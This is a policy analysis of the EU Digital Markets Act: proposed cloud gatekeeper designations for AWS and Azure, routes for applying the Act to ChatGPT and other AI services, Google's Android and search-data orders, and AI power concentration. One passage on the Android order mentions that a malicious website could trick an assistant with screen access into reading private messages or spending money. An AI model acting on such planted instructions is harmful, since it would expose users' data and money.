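Prices and contracts can also discourage customers from moving. Providers have charged "egress fees" for taking data out of their clouds, and they give discounts to customers that commit to spending a certain amount. Microsoft's licensing terms make Windows Server and SQL Server, two of its widely used products, substantially more expensive to run on a competitor's cloud than on Azure.

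The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) completed a full investigation of these practices in July 2025. It found that the practices harmed competition and that AWS and Microsoft each had significant market power in British cloud infrastructure. ICLE treats these findings as the strongest argument against its own position, but says they don't prove entrenchment under the Act.

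ICLE's evidence that customers can leave is mixed. In 2024, Google, AWS and Microsoft abolished or sharply reduced egress fees for customers leaving their clouds. This made switching cheaper, but a company with an app built on AWS's own tools still has to rewrite it to move.

ICLE also cites a 2026 survey by Flexera, a software company, of 753 people who make decisions about cloud services. In it, 83% said their organisation ran some or significant workloads (applications or tasks) on AWS, and 79% said the same of Azure, so at least 62% must use both. But a company that uses both may simply keep its website on AWS and its office systems on Azure, and find it hard to move either. The CMA made the same point about British customers. The survey also shows that few organisations do without Amazon and Microsoft, which fits the Commission's view better than ICLE's.

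A better argument is that providers compete hard for new work. They offer credits and discounts to win customers who may later find it difficult to leave, so customers receive some of the profit from lock-in upfront. ICLE adds that if a provider treated existing customers badly, it would lose their next project to a competitor.

This protects a growing company more than one whose systems are complete and seldom change. ICLE itself notes that providers negotiate large discounts with each customer individually. They can therefore charge less for new work without lowering the price of work that is already locked in. The Commission's finding on switching costs seems sound, even though providers do compete for new customers.

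### Market position and investment

The Commission's June announcement gave no market shares. ICLE cites Synergy Research Group's estimates of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, which show AWS's share falling from about 32% in 2021 to 28% in early 2026, while Microsoft's rose to 21% and Google's to 14%. ICLE sees this as a sign that rivals can still contest the market.

AWS's share is falling slowly, however. It fell by about four percentage points in roughly five years, and at that rate AWS would still have about a fifth of the world market in 2036. The market's quarterly revenue also grew 35% in a year, to $129 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so AWS's smaller share was still worth about $36 billion that quarter.

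Amazon's falling market share is some evidence that it isn't entrenched, but Microsoft's share has been rising. Each service has to qualify individually, as ICLE stresses, so AWS and Azure's combined share of more than half the EU market proves little. The Commission would need to explain separately why rivals cannot challenge Azure, and lock-in through Microsoft's business software might be a large part of that explanation. Microsoft's licensing practices provide no grounds for designating AWS. ICLE objects that they can't justify designating Azure either, because they concern a neighbouring market, but the Act allows the Commission to consider how a company's different businesses support one another.

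ICLE's evidence on prices comes from a study of AWS between 2009 and 2016. The study found that prices, adjusted for improvements in quality, fell rapidly, and fell fastest after Microsoft and Google had become large competitors. ICLE concedes that list prices for some services have changed little since the mid-2010s. Better products and private discounts may have kept lowering the real cost, but a study that ends in 2016 cannot show how competitive the market was ten years later.

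The Commission treats investment far above competitors' as a sign of power, since few companies can afford to build data centres on the same scale. Amazon says designation could discourage investment and innovation in Europe, according to Foo, in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*. Amazon's statement gives no estimate of how much investment would be at risk. Once Amazon is designated, building another data centre won't add to its duties, but the rules could still lower its expected profits. A company not yet designated, such as Google, might worry that heavy investment would later count against it.

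### AI tools and partnerships

The Commission says that AI is greatly increasing demand for cloud services and that AWS and Azure keep much of the new demand within their own ecosystems. A customer that wants a particular AI model may choose the cloud that offers it and then buy storage and databases there too.

ICLE argues that AI has made the cloud market more competitive. AI has helped Oracle gain customers and has supported "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in computing power for AI. Five neoclouds are now among the world's thirty largest cloud providers. Developers of AI models commonly use several clouds, and most of the leading partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers are not exclusive.

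These accounts are compatible. Neoclouds earned about $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about 5% of the market. That is impressive for new companies but less than a fifth of AWS's revenue. They also compete mainly for AI work, so a bank that trains a model on a neocloud may keep its customer records and payment systems on Azure.

It is less clear that AI tools cause lock-in. If customers choose AWS or Azure because its AI tools are better, that is ordinary competition. It becomes a problem if the tools work badly with other clouds, or if a partnership keeps a sought-after model away from competing providers. The Commission would need to show that this happens, and its public summary does not go into that detail.

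ICLE also demands a detailed explanation of any forecast that AI will entrench the two companies, but the Commission relies on their current position. AI is additional evidence, and the Commission's case could succeed without it.

### The omission of Google Cloud

Microsoft's main public objection is that the Commission has left out Google, a powerful competitor. In the statement that Foo quotes, Microsoft warns that ignoring Google Cloud and Gemini, Google's family of AI models, will "tilt the market in a harmful way". Before the June findings, the German newspaper Handelsblatt had reported that the Act would not apply to Google's cloud at first, according to osna.fm's *EU Targets Cloud Giants Amazon and Microsoft with Sweeping DMA Regulations*.

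The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies and strongly supports the designations, has the same concern. In *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, its European director, Max von Thun, says covering only Amazon and Microsoft could give Google an unfair advantage and do little for providers outside the largest three. The institute wants Google Cloud investigated too. It accepts that Google's share is smaller but argues that the cloud business strengthens Google in AI, search, video streaming and advertising.

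ICLE does not ask the Commission to designate Google, but it uses Google's omission to question the Commission's method. Google has about 14% of the world market and Microsoft has 21%, and the Act sets no cutoff between those figures. ICLE gives this as an example of the undisclosed thresholds it warns about.

There are plausible grounds for treating Google Cloud differently, since Azure is one and a half times its size and the CMA found market power only at AWS and Microsoft. The Commission ought to say whether this is why it left Google Cloud out. The omission probably wouldn't save Microsoft in court, because the Commission must designate any service that it has shown to meet the criteria. Microsoft's complaint is more likely to lead to a later case against Google.

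### Technological sovereignty

The omission also matters because the EU wants to rely less on foreign technology. Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers in tech sovereignty push* (2026) presents the June findings as part of that effort, and Virkkunen said that fair cloud markets would help to secure Europe's "tech sovereignty". The Open Markets Institute warns that dependence on Amazon and Microsoft exposes Europe to coercion and interference by foreign actors.

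Around the same time, the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. The proposal includes new rules for buying cloud services under sensitive public contracts, according to PYMNTS. One reason for the proposal was that European providers' share of their home market had fallen from about 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, ICLE reports.

ICLE is right that being foreign does not make a company a gatekeeper, and that the Commission can't use sovereignty as a substitute for missing evidence. But a political motive wouldn't make the designations unlawful if AWS and Azure met the criteria. The Digital Markets Act is also a poor tool for helping European providers in particular, because if leaving AWS becomes easier, many customers may go to Google Cloud or Oracle. Public procurement rules can direct work to European companies much more reliably, though governments might then pay more or get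 a less capable service.

### Amazon's case for relying on the Data Act

Amazon says that the EU already has comprehensive cloud regulation in the Data Act. The Act requires cloud providers of every size to remove commercial, technical and contractual obstacles to switching. Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge a departing customer no more than the switch costs the provider. From that date, it may not charge for switching at all, including for moving data out. The Act also contains rules to help customers get similar results from a new provider and to make different clouds work together.

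This argument is serious because the Data Act addresses the cost of leaving more directly than the Digital Markets Act does, and also applies to Google. The French competition authority concluded in 2023 that existing competition law and the proposed Data Act could deal with most of the risks it had found. The Dutch authority, now part of the Commission's investigative team, also saw the Data Act as the proper answer to lock-in. ICLE argues that the Commission should see whether the ban on switching charges works before adding more rules.

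But the Data Act is mainly about switching. It is much less useful against a provider that uses its customers' confidential data to compete with them, or that charges more for its software on other companies' clouds. National authorities enforce the Data Act and member states set the penalties, whereas the Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act. The Open Markets Institute wants the Commission to use both laws together, along with the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. Overlap could be costly, though, if two regulators asked for different technical solutions to the same problem.

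ICLE cites the United Kingdom as an example of a lighter approach. The CMA group that investigated the market recommended that its board give priority to formal investigations of AWS and Microsoft under the UK's digital markets law. In March 2026 the board instead accepted voluntary commitments on egress fees and interoperability. It also opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, including the licensing problem.

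This supports ICLE's position less than it first appears to. The officials who had examined the evidence in most detail wanted to go further, and the CMA cannot enforce the commitments it accepted. Part of the package extended the EU's switching standards to British customers, so Britain was relying on binding rules elsewhere. However, the board left itself free to see whether the commitments worked before deciding whether to open a cloud investigation.

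### Which duties suit a service sold to businesses

Many of the Act's duties, such as offering a choice of default browser, would mean little for AWS or Azure, which rent out servers. Foo's report lists data portability, interoperability and limits on self-preferencing among the consequences of designation, but only data portability clearly applies to cloud services as the Act stands. The self-preferencing rule concerns ranking, which the Act defines in terms of services such as marketplaces, social networks and search engines. The main interoperability duty covers operating systems and virtual assistants.

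The third investigation is examining four groups of practices, which the existing duties cover unevenly:

| Practice | Most relevant existing duty | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to data | Article 6(10) gives businesses free access to data that they and their customers generate; Article 6(2) stops the gatekeeper from using businesses' private data to compete with them | Work needed to make an app run on another cloud |
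| Barriers to interoperability | None written for cloud services | Connections between one provider's tools and another's |
| Tying and bundling | Article 5(8) prevents a gatekeeper from requiring customers to sign up for another of its large core platform services | Discounts for buying products together; higher software prices on other clouds |
| Unbalanced contract terms | Article 6(13) requires proportionate conditions for ending a service | Unfair terms that have nothing to do with leaving |

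Two of the current duties could help some cloud customers. A company that sells database software on AWS while competing with Amazon's own databases would benefit from Article 6(2), and any customer with a harsh exit clause could use Article 6(13). But neither duty would help much with the technical work of moving, which is often the largest obstacle. ICLE notes that some commentators think none of the current duties directly addresses the problems in cloud markets, which is slightly too strong.

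The Commission could fill some of these gaps without new legislation. Cloud computing is already on the Act's list, so a delegated act could extend to it the duty to provide interoperability or the duty to offer fair access terms. It would be harder to use a delegated act to ban discounts for committed spending, since no existing duty covers discounts. Such a ban might also raise prices for customers who are happy to commit.

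The Open Markets Institute wants the Commission to confirm the designations quickly and amend the duties so that they fully cover unfair cloud practices. Its February 2026 report, *Taming the Hyperscalers*, had already recommended both steps. ICLE thinks designating first is backward, because the Commission wouldn't yet know whether the resulting duties were suitable.

The timetable makes ICLE's objection less serious than it sounds. The third investigation's report is due by 18 May 2027. If the Commission designated AWS and Azure in December 2026, their duties would start only in June 2027, after the report is due. Any delegated act would probably come later still, so unless the Commission finished the third investigation early, Amazon and Microsoft would probably spend their first months as cloud gatekeepers under duties that legislators wrote mainly for app stores, marketplaces and search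 engines.

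## Applying the Act to AI services

Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or other material on request, is not on the Act's list of core platform services. Legislators settled the list in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission can designate a company only for a listed service, so an AI product comes under the Act only if it belongs to one of the ten listed categories or forms part of a service that does. To cover any other AI product, Parliament and the Council would have to add a category.

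| Route | What it could cover | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a service already designated | AI summaries in Google Search, AI models built into Android | Reaches only existing gatekeepers |
| Online search engine | Chatbots that search the web | May leave out conversations that involve no search |
| Virtual assistant | Chatbots that open other services or control devices | Presumption requires 10,000 EU developers who offer something through the assistant |
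| Online intermediation service | Agents that bring customers to businesses under contract | Misses agents that use a shop's website as a customer would |
| New category | Whatever legislators decide to define | Would take years |

### AI built into a designated service

The quickest way to apply the Act to AI needs no new designation, because a gatekeeper's duties for a designated service extend to the AI inside it. For example, the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a guide to its 2026 order on Android, treats Google's preinstalled Gemini Nano models, which run on the phone itself, as part of the operating system. Google must therefore let other developers' apps use the models on the same terms as its own apps.

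According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament, the Council* (2026), officials have been discussing with gatekeepers how the ban on combining personal data without consent applies to training and "grounding" AI models. Grounding means giving a model outside information on which to base its answers.

This route does not cover OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, which are not gatekeepers, and it has gaps even for companies that are. When Meta barred other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp, the Commission turned to competition law, although WhatsApp is a designated service. The Act's messaging duty helps only other messaging services, and its duty to offer businesses fair access terms does not cover messaging apps. The Commission is also using competition law to investigate how Google uses online content for AI.

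### Chatbots as search engines or virtual assistants

The Act takes its definition of a search engine from an earlier EU regulation. The service must let people enter a query on any subject, search in principle all websites, and return results "in any format". A service that gives written answers based on web pages could meet that definition.

The Digital Services Act defines search engines in almost the same way as the Digital Markets Act. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, giving OpenAI until January 2027 to meet extra duties such as assessing risks to minors and elections (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation does not bind the Commission under the Digital Markets Act, but officials would find it awkward to argue later that ChatGPT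 is not a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, conclude that gatekeeper designation "no longer looks far-fetched", though they say the test for it is heavier.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT counts as search. Stan (2026) says in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers the part that retrieves information, not the conversational part. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the decision does not appear to separate the two, and that the conversational part might still fall under the required risk assessment as a related system. Under the Digital Markets Act, counting only retrieval as search could leave large gaps. The rule against self-preferencing would apply if ChatGPT recommended a hotel after searching the web, but might not if it recommended one from what it had learned in training.

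The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests and uses them to give access to other services or to control connected devices. A chatbot that books a taxi through another company's app fits this definition well, but one that explains the French Revolution does not. ChatGPT could qualify as both a search engine and a virtual assistant, which carry different duties. The owner of a designated search engine must share search data with rivals and give businesses fair access terms. The owner of a designated assistant must let other companies' products use the same features as its own products. Both must rank results fairly.

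Listing a type of service in the Act does not guarantee that the Commission will regulate it. Virtual assistants have been on the list from the start, yet the Commission has never designated a company for one, not even Apple for Siri or Amazon for Alexa.

### Agents as intermediaries

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user, such as finding and buying a pair of shoes. It resembles a marketplace in that it can determine which sellers a customer sees. But it qualifies as an online intermediation service only if it helps businesses offer goods or services to consumers and its provider has contracts with those businesses.

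An agent whose owner signs up shops and takes a commission on each sale would probably qualify. An agent that fills in the order form on a shop's ordinary website probably would not, because the shop has no agreement with the agent's owner and may not know that software placed the order. Such an agent could have just as much influence over which shops succeed. It might still count as a virtual assistant, since it gives its user access to other services, but the shops would not count towards the 10,000 business users unless they had built something for it.

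Once ChatGPT counts as a search engine, the Act could also cover OpenAI's advertising as a separate service, because it covers an advertising service if its owner also provides another core platform service. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe shortly before the August designation.

### Adding a category

Under Article 19, the Commission can open a market investigation into whether to add a service to the list. Three or more member states can also ask for one, and the Commission then has four months to decide whether there are reasonable grounds to open it. It must publish its findings within 18 months of opening the investigation, with a legislative proposal if it thinks one is needed. Parliament and the Council must then agree to any change.

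If the Commission opened an investigation in January 2027 and used all 18 months, its report would come in July 2028. If the amendment then took as long as the original Act, it would enter into force around mid-2030. Companies would still have to notify the Commission, wait for designation and prepare, so their first duties would probably start in 2031. The Commission could save time by proposing an amendment without an Article 19 investigation, but it would have less evidence to persuade governments.

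Defining the category would also be difficult, because "generative AI" could mean a chatbot, the model behind it, or paid access that lets other companies build the model into their own products. Paid access raises much the same question as cloud computing, which is whether a supplier of an important input is a gateway to customers.

### ChatGPT against the thresholds

OpenAI publishes EU user figures only for ChatGPT's search function. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* that the latest figure is an average of about 159.1 million users a month. That is more than three times the threshold and well above the 125 million users TikTok had when the Commission assessed it. The table shows where ChatGPT, treated as a search engine, stood in December 2026, when the last completed financial year was 2025.

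| Threshold | ChatGPT search | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Average market value of €75 billion over the last year | Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and $500 billion a year later | Yes |
| Or EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of three years | Worldwide revenue of about $4 billion in 2024 | No, but one financial test is enough |
| Same service in three member states | Available throughout the EU | Yes |
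| 45 million monthly end users | 120.4 million on average from April to September 2025; 159.1 million in the latest figure | Yes |
| 10,000 yearly business users | EU businesses whose websites are in the search index | Almost certainly |
| Both user figures in each of three years | 11.2 million end users in the six months to October 2024 | No |

The three-year condition is the only obstacle. ChatGPT search averaged 41.3 million users between October 2024 and March 2025 and grew quickly afterwards, so 2025 was almost certainly its first year above 45 million. If it stays above that level, its third year will end in December 2027. OpenAI would then have to notify the Commission by the end of February 2028, the Commission would have until about May to designate it, and the duties would begin around November 2028. The user figures come from reports under the Digital Services Act, which counts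 users slightly differently, but ChatGPT is too far above the threshold for the difference to matter much.

On business users, OpenAI could argue that part of the search index belongs to other companies whose technology it uses, but its own index would probably contain far more than 10,000 European business sites.

Treating ChatGPT as a virtual assistant would make the end-user threshold easier to reach and the business-user threshold harder. The end-user count would include people who never search the web, for whom OpenAI publishes no EU figure. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users worldwide in December 2024, so it may have had 45 million monthly users in the EU during that year, which would make 2026 its third qualifying year. But an assistant's business users are developers who offer an app for it or make an existing app work through it. It is doubtful that 10,000 developers based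 in the EU did this for ChatGPT in 2024.

The Commission could open an investigation under Article 3(8) without waiting for the presumption to apply, and designate ChatGPT on the evidence, perhaps as an emerging gatekeeper with only some of the duties. If it began in January 2027 and met its twelve-month target, the duties would start in July 2028, about four months before the full set would apply under the ordinary route. That is a small gain for a year's work by officials, and a later start would make it smaller.

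OpenAI could also rebut the presumption. Microsoft kept Bing off the list by showing that Google Search was 25 times larger. OpenAI might make a similar comparison for ChatGPT based on the number of searches, since the Commission says Google still has more than 90% of the market. Comparing the number of users would help OpenAI much less. OpenAI could also deny that ChatGPT is a search engine, but the August designation would weaken that defence.

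As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that OpenAI had notified the Commission about ChatGPT under the Digital Markets Act, or that the Commission had opened an investigation into designating it.

### What the 2026 review said about AI

AI and cloud computing were the most prominent subjects in the consultation for the European Commission's April 2026 review. The Commission had sent a separate questionnaire on AI, and respondents wanted the Act applied fully to AI services and its scope extended where necessary. The Commission grouped their concerns under five themes: access to operating systems, gatekeepers favouring their own AI, access to data, dependence on cloud providers, and cooperation between regulators.

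The Commission declined to revise the Act. It said the question is often whether an AI product is an integral part of a designated service, and so already covered, or a distinct service that might need its own designation. It promised to examine in particular whether some distinct services should be designated as virtual assistants. It will also consider whether to update existing duties for AI, which it could do by delegated act.

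The Commission set no date for deciding about virtual assistants and did not open an Article 19 investigation. It preferred to learn first from two cases it had already begun against Google, both based on duties that have applied since March 2024.

### Opening Android to rival assistants

About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device. They can install ChatGPT or another assistant as an app, but Google reserved many of the most useful functions for its own assistant, Gemini. The Commission opened specification proceedings on 27 January 2026 under Article 6(7), the duty to give other companies the same access to an operating system as the gatekeeper's own products have. It sent Google draft measures in April, as the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android* (2026) records, and adopted a binding decision on 16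 July. The decision covers eleven features:

| Purpose | Features that rival assistants will be able to use |
|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | A long press on the home button; a spoken wake word, even with the screen off |
| Understanding what the user needs | Data that apps store on the phone; unprompted suggestions based on context; live input from the microphone, camera and screen |
| Acting for the user | Direct links to other apps; operating apps in a hidden window as a person would; changing phone settings |
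| Using the phone's resources | Google's built-in AI models; the assistant company's own models; running in the background |

For example, someone could ask a rival assistant to order everything on a shopping list. The assistant would read the list, open the supermarket's app and place the order while the person did something else on the phone.

Google must provide all eleven features free of charge, including on Android phones from other manufacturers. The features must work as well for rivals as for Gemini, and Google may not reserve them for the user's default assistant. If Google adds a function to one of them for its own services, it must offer that function to others at the same time. Most of the measures are due with the next major version of Android, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

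These functions are riskier than those in the Apple decisions. An assistant that can read the screen and press buttons could also read private messages or spend money, and a malicious website might trick it into doing either. Google has warned that giving outside apps such deep access would bypass safety protections and invite a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*).

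The Commission addressed part of this concern. For five of the most sensitive features, including operating other apps and reading their stored data, Google may require an assistant to meet objective privacy and security standards. Google must publish its final conditions by 1 May 2027. Both Google and independent certifiers will assess assistants, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks. Users must also consent. This is a better safeguard than user consent alone, which is the main protection for the list of saved Wi-Fi networks that Apple must share. However, four weeks may be too short to test an agent that can do almost anything its user can, and an assistant that passes may change with its next update.

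Google's warning would be more persuasive if Google had also kept these functions out of Gemini. A web page can mislead Gemini too, although Google can monitor and correct its own product more easily than someone else's.

The Commission justified the order partly by saying that Gemini was "uniquely placed" to become the leading AI service on mobile devices. It did not have to prove this prediction, because Android was already designated and the duty already applied. Designating Gemini or any other assistant would have required much more evidence and probably another year.

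### Sharing Google's search data

The second case concerned Article 6(11), which requires Google to share anonymised data about what people search for, what results they see and what they click. Search engines use this data to learn which results satisfy people, and small ones have too few users to collect enough of their own. Many chatbots also need good search because they look up web pages before answering.

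Google had offered a dataset since 2024, but it removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries and refused to supply the data to chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* on search data, two years of talks did not solve these problems. The Commission opened specification proceedings on the same day as the Android case and decided both on 16 July. Its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced the two decisions.

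Google must now share the data it uses to improve its own search engine, after anonymising it in three main steps:

1. It removes usernames, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can easily link one person's searches together.
2. It deletes unusually long queries and those containing rare terms, such as passwords, street addresses or full names.
3. It makes details such as location less precise, and deletes further queries where necessary, until every user is in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language.

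Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that recipients will get daily records, with locations given by NUTS 3 region, a statistical area that usually has 150,000 to 800,000 people. Google must wait at least seven days after a search before sending the data. Each recipient can get access for up to five years, which should encourage it to build its own technology instead of relying on Google's data permanently.

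The second step protects people but also removes some of the most valuable records. A small search engine can learn from its own users what people want when they type "weather", but it needs help with unusual queries, which are the most likely to contain rare terms. The new dataset should be far better than Google's first offer, but no one will know whether it is good enough until rivals test it.

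Providers of chatbots with a search function can apply for the data, but they may use it only to improve search. They may not train general-purpose AI models on it or systematically copy Google's results. Independent auditors must check each recipient before it gets any data, again within six months, and then every year. The restriction to search will be hard to enforce because a modern chatbot's search system and language model work closely together, and an improvement in one can easily carry over to the other.

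An applicant also needs at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU. It must have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. These conditions keep out companies that only want the data, but they also exclude some real competitors. A five-year-old software company that launched its first search engine this year would not qualify under either option and would have to wait.

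The price covers the extra cost of preparing and sending the data, plus a reasonable return on the capital this requires. Google can charge more to a recipient that is large enough to meet the gatekeeper thresholds itself. The Commission thus anticipated that one gatekeeper's data might help another company become a gatekeeper. OpenAI is an obvious candidate, since ChatGPT search had been available for two years by October 2026.

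Google had to finalise the dataset in November 2026 and must announce its price and start sharing in January 2027.

### Google's appeals

Google has challenged both decisions in the General Court, arguing that they weaken privacy protections and create security risks (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). According to Euronews, Google also says that Android is already open to other services and objects that people's searches would be shared without their knowledge or consent. Google has asked the court to suspend the search-data order while the case continues (The News International, *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*, 2026). No ruling on that request was public by early December.

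The court refused to suspend TikTok's designation in 2024, but Google has a better argument for urgency. If it wins after rivals have received the data, the judgment cannot undo what they have learned from it. But the first recipients must pass an audit and accept strict limits on use, and a long suspension would also harm search engines that have waited since 2024 for usable data. The Android order is less urgent because its main deadline is eight months away.

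The Android appeal may matter more in the long run. Apple is already contesting Article 6(7) in its own cases, and if either Google or Apple persuaded the judges that the duty itself is unlawful, the Commission would lose its main tool for opening phones to rival AI services.

### Whether to list AI now

Adding generative AI to the Act's list of services would not make the Act's duties apply to ChatGPT sooner. Supporters of listing argue that the market moves too fast for a law written before ChatGPT, and the growth of ChatGPT search supports them. It went from 11.2 million EU users to 159.1 million in less than two years, yet under the ordinary presumption its duties would not begin until late 2028. That delay comes from the three-year condition, which would also apply to a new category, and the amendment would probably take effect after ChatGPT had already qualified as a search engine.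 To speed up designation, legislators could shorten the three-year period or the Commission could use Article 3(8).

A new category would make more difference for products that fit none of the existing ones, such as a companion chatbot that neither searches the web nor opens other services, or a model that thousands of businesses build into their own software. There is a reasonable case for an Article 19 investigation into such models, because those businesses could find it expensive to change supplier. The investigation would not commit anyone to legislation, and without it legislators may lack evidence when they need it.

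The Commission considers the existing categories enough for now. The Google decisions are good evidence for this, since both proceedings went from opening to a binding order in less than six months without any change to the law. The leading chatbots are also adding search and connections to other apps, which brings them closer to the Act's definitions. However, this approach works only if the Commission uses the categories, and it has not designated any virtual assistant despite having had the power to do so since 2023. It also needed competition law to deal with Meta's exclusion of rival assistants from WhatsApp.

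Opponents of early intervention worry that the duties would burden the companies most likely to challenge today's gatekeepers. Bostoen and Monti raised this concern about emerging gatekeepers in general, and it applies especially to OpenAI, because ChatGPT is the most serious new competitor Google Search has faced in Europe for many years. If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, OpenAI would have to share its search data with any other search engine that asked. Article 6(11) makes no exception for Google, so a duty meant to weaken Google's advantage could help it catch up with a rival.

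The same objection is much weaker against the orders on Android and search data, although the Commission also issued these before the market for AI assistants had settled. They place the burden on Google and make entry easier for everyone else, including companies far smaller than OpenAI. OpenAI is also not a fragile start-up. Investors valued it at $500 billion three years after the Act came into force, so the prospect of European duties had evidently not deterred them.

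If the Commission wants to act on ChatGPT before 2028, the short list of obligations for emerging gatekeepers would avoid the worst of these effects. It leaves out the duty to share search data but includes users' right to transfer their own data, which could let people take their past conversations to another assistant. That would be a relatively small burden on OpenAI now, and it would matter more as assistants come to rely on stored information about each user.

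## The Act as a model for graduated responses to AI power concentration

A right to move past conversations to another assistant would help people leave OpenAI, but an AI company can also gain power in ways that have little to do with its users. It might own much of the world's AI computing power, keep its best model for itself, or become a supplier that governments cannot replace. AI power concentration is a few actors gaining outsized economic or political control through AI, by any of these routes. The Digital Markets Act's method might be useful against this problem, although legislators did not write the law for it. The law fixes in advance which companies it presumes powerful, makes them argue for any exception, and sets out what happens if they disobey. Some parts of this method would suit AI companies much better than other parts would.

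### What the figures would miss

Fixed numerical thresholds are as convenient for regulating AI as for regulating platforms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on leading AI companies, explains that regulators favour thresholds for computing power, revenue or spending because such thresholds are easier to administer and more predictable, although they are imperfect proxies for risk.

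The Digital Markets Act's own figures would transfer badly, because they measure money and customers:

| Source of power | Why the Act's figures miss it | What a law could measure instead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | It matters only if it raises turnover or market value | Yearly spending on computing |
| Model capability | A better model changes nothing until more people use it | Computing used in training; test results |
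| Use inside the company | Employees are not customers of a listed service | Research spending; reports on internal use |
| Government dependence | A ministry may count as a single customer | Essential public systems that rely on the company |
| Political influence | No figure relates to it | Lobbying and public contracts, though only roughly |

The Act's clearest gap is AI that a company uses only internally. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine a developer that uses a powerful model only to make money on the financial markets. However rich it became, it would have no business users and so could not be a gateway. The Act also applies only to services that a gatekeeper offers to businesses or people in the EU.

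Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a sample law that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It doesn't require customers or a three-year record, so it could apply to a company before it releases its first product. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems, so a high enough spending threshold would exempt start-ups.

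*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written to advise the state's government, by contrast considered thresholds based on the developer generally undesirable. It also advised against relying on training computation alone. Looking beyond company size makes sense when the concern is a dangerous model, since a fairly small company could build one. But the company is the more natural unit when the concern is concentrated power, because it holds the computers, contracts and staff as well as the models.

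Regulators could also measure the concentration of a whole market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, describes an index that competition authorities use when reviewing mergers. The index adds up the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 2,500 for four equal firms and 10,000 for a monopoly. But the paper cites economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power. A regulator would also have to define the market first, which is one of the slow steps the Digital Markets Act was meant to avoid.

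### Who has to prove what

The Act's reversed burden of proof suits AI better than its numerical thresholds do, because an AI company knows how much computing power it uses and what its unreleased models do, while a regulator mostly has to guess.

The presumption still needs a trigger that companies cannot avoid by remaining ignorant of their models' dangerous properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if the law applied only to models with proven dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. A company cannot avoid a spending threshold this way, though it may try to move spending elsewhere.

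The Digital Markets Act counts business partners as a single company only if one controls the other, meaning it can exercise decisive influence over it. In April 2026 CNBC reported that Google would invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, a deal cited in ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*. If such a stake falls short of control, the Act treats the investor and the developer as separate companies, even if the investor supplies much of the developer's money and computing power. A law on AI power concentration would also need to count large minority stakes and computing contracts.

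Fixed thresholds will always miss some firms, so the second, discretionary route to designation is worth keeping. ICLE points out that the pending decisions on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services would be the first to rest entirely on qualitative criteria, since even iPadOS met one of the two user thresholds. The drawback of discretion is that it invites complaints about which firms are chosen, such as those from Microsoft and the Open Markets Institute about the omission of Google's cloud.

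The Commission's discretion is narrow for AI, though, because it covers only listed services. A separate law would need a different test, such as whether customers and public authorities could replace the company within a reasonable time.

### Early duties and late penalties

The lighter tier for emerging gatekeepers is the part of the Act closest to a graduated response, but the Commission must investigate and forecast that a company will become entrenched before it can impose any duties. An AI law could instead apply its first tier automatically and keep the duties light. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the chief task of AI regulation, at least for now, is to help governments and the public understand the risks. That suggests starting with reporting duties. A regulator can ask a company how much computing power it has without predicting that it will become entrenched, and answering is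 a small burden for a company that never becomes powerful.

The Act's escalating penalties are the weakest part to copy because they punish violations, not growth in power. Fines based on turnover also deter a company less when its value depends mostly on expected future earnings. On OpenAI's 2024 figures, the maximum fine for a first breach would have been about $400 million, or roughly 0.25% of its investors' valuation of the company, and they could easily have paid it.

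Forced sales could work less well for an AI model than for a hotel-booking business, because the seller could keep a copy of the model and its researchers would still know how to build the next one. Separating a cloud business from a model developer would probably be more effective, because data centres are much harder to duplicate. The temporary ban on acquisitions would also suit AI, provided it covered the partnerships and hiring deals that AI companies often use instead of buying a company outright.

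### From crossing the thresholds to a first fine

The delay built into the Act is a bigger problem for AI than for app stores. The table adds up the steps for a company that has just met all the thresholds, and compares them with Apple's first case, using the dates in the European Commission's review. Apple had been large enough for years, so the table counts its delay from 2 May 2023, when the Act began to apply.

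| Step | The Act's deadlines | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying the Commission | 2 months | 2 months |
| Designation | 45 working days | 2 months |
| Preparing to comply | 6 months | 6 months |
| Wait before a case opens | None assumed | Under 3 weeks |
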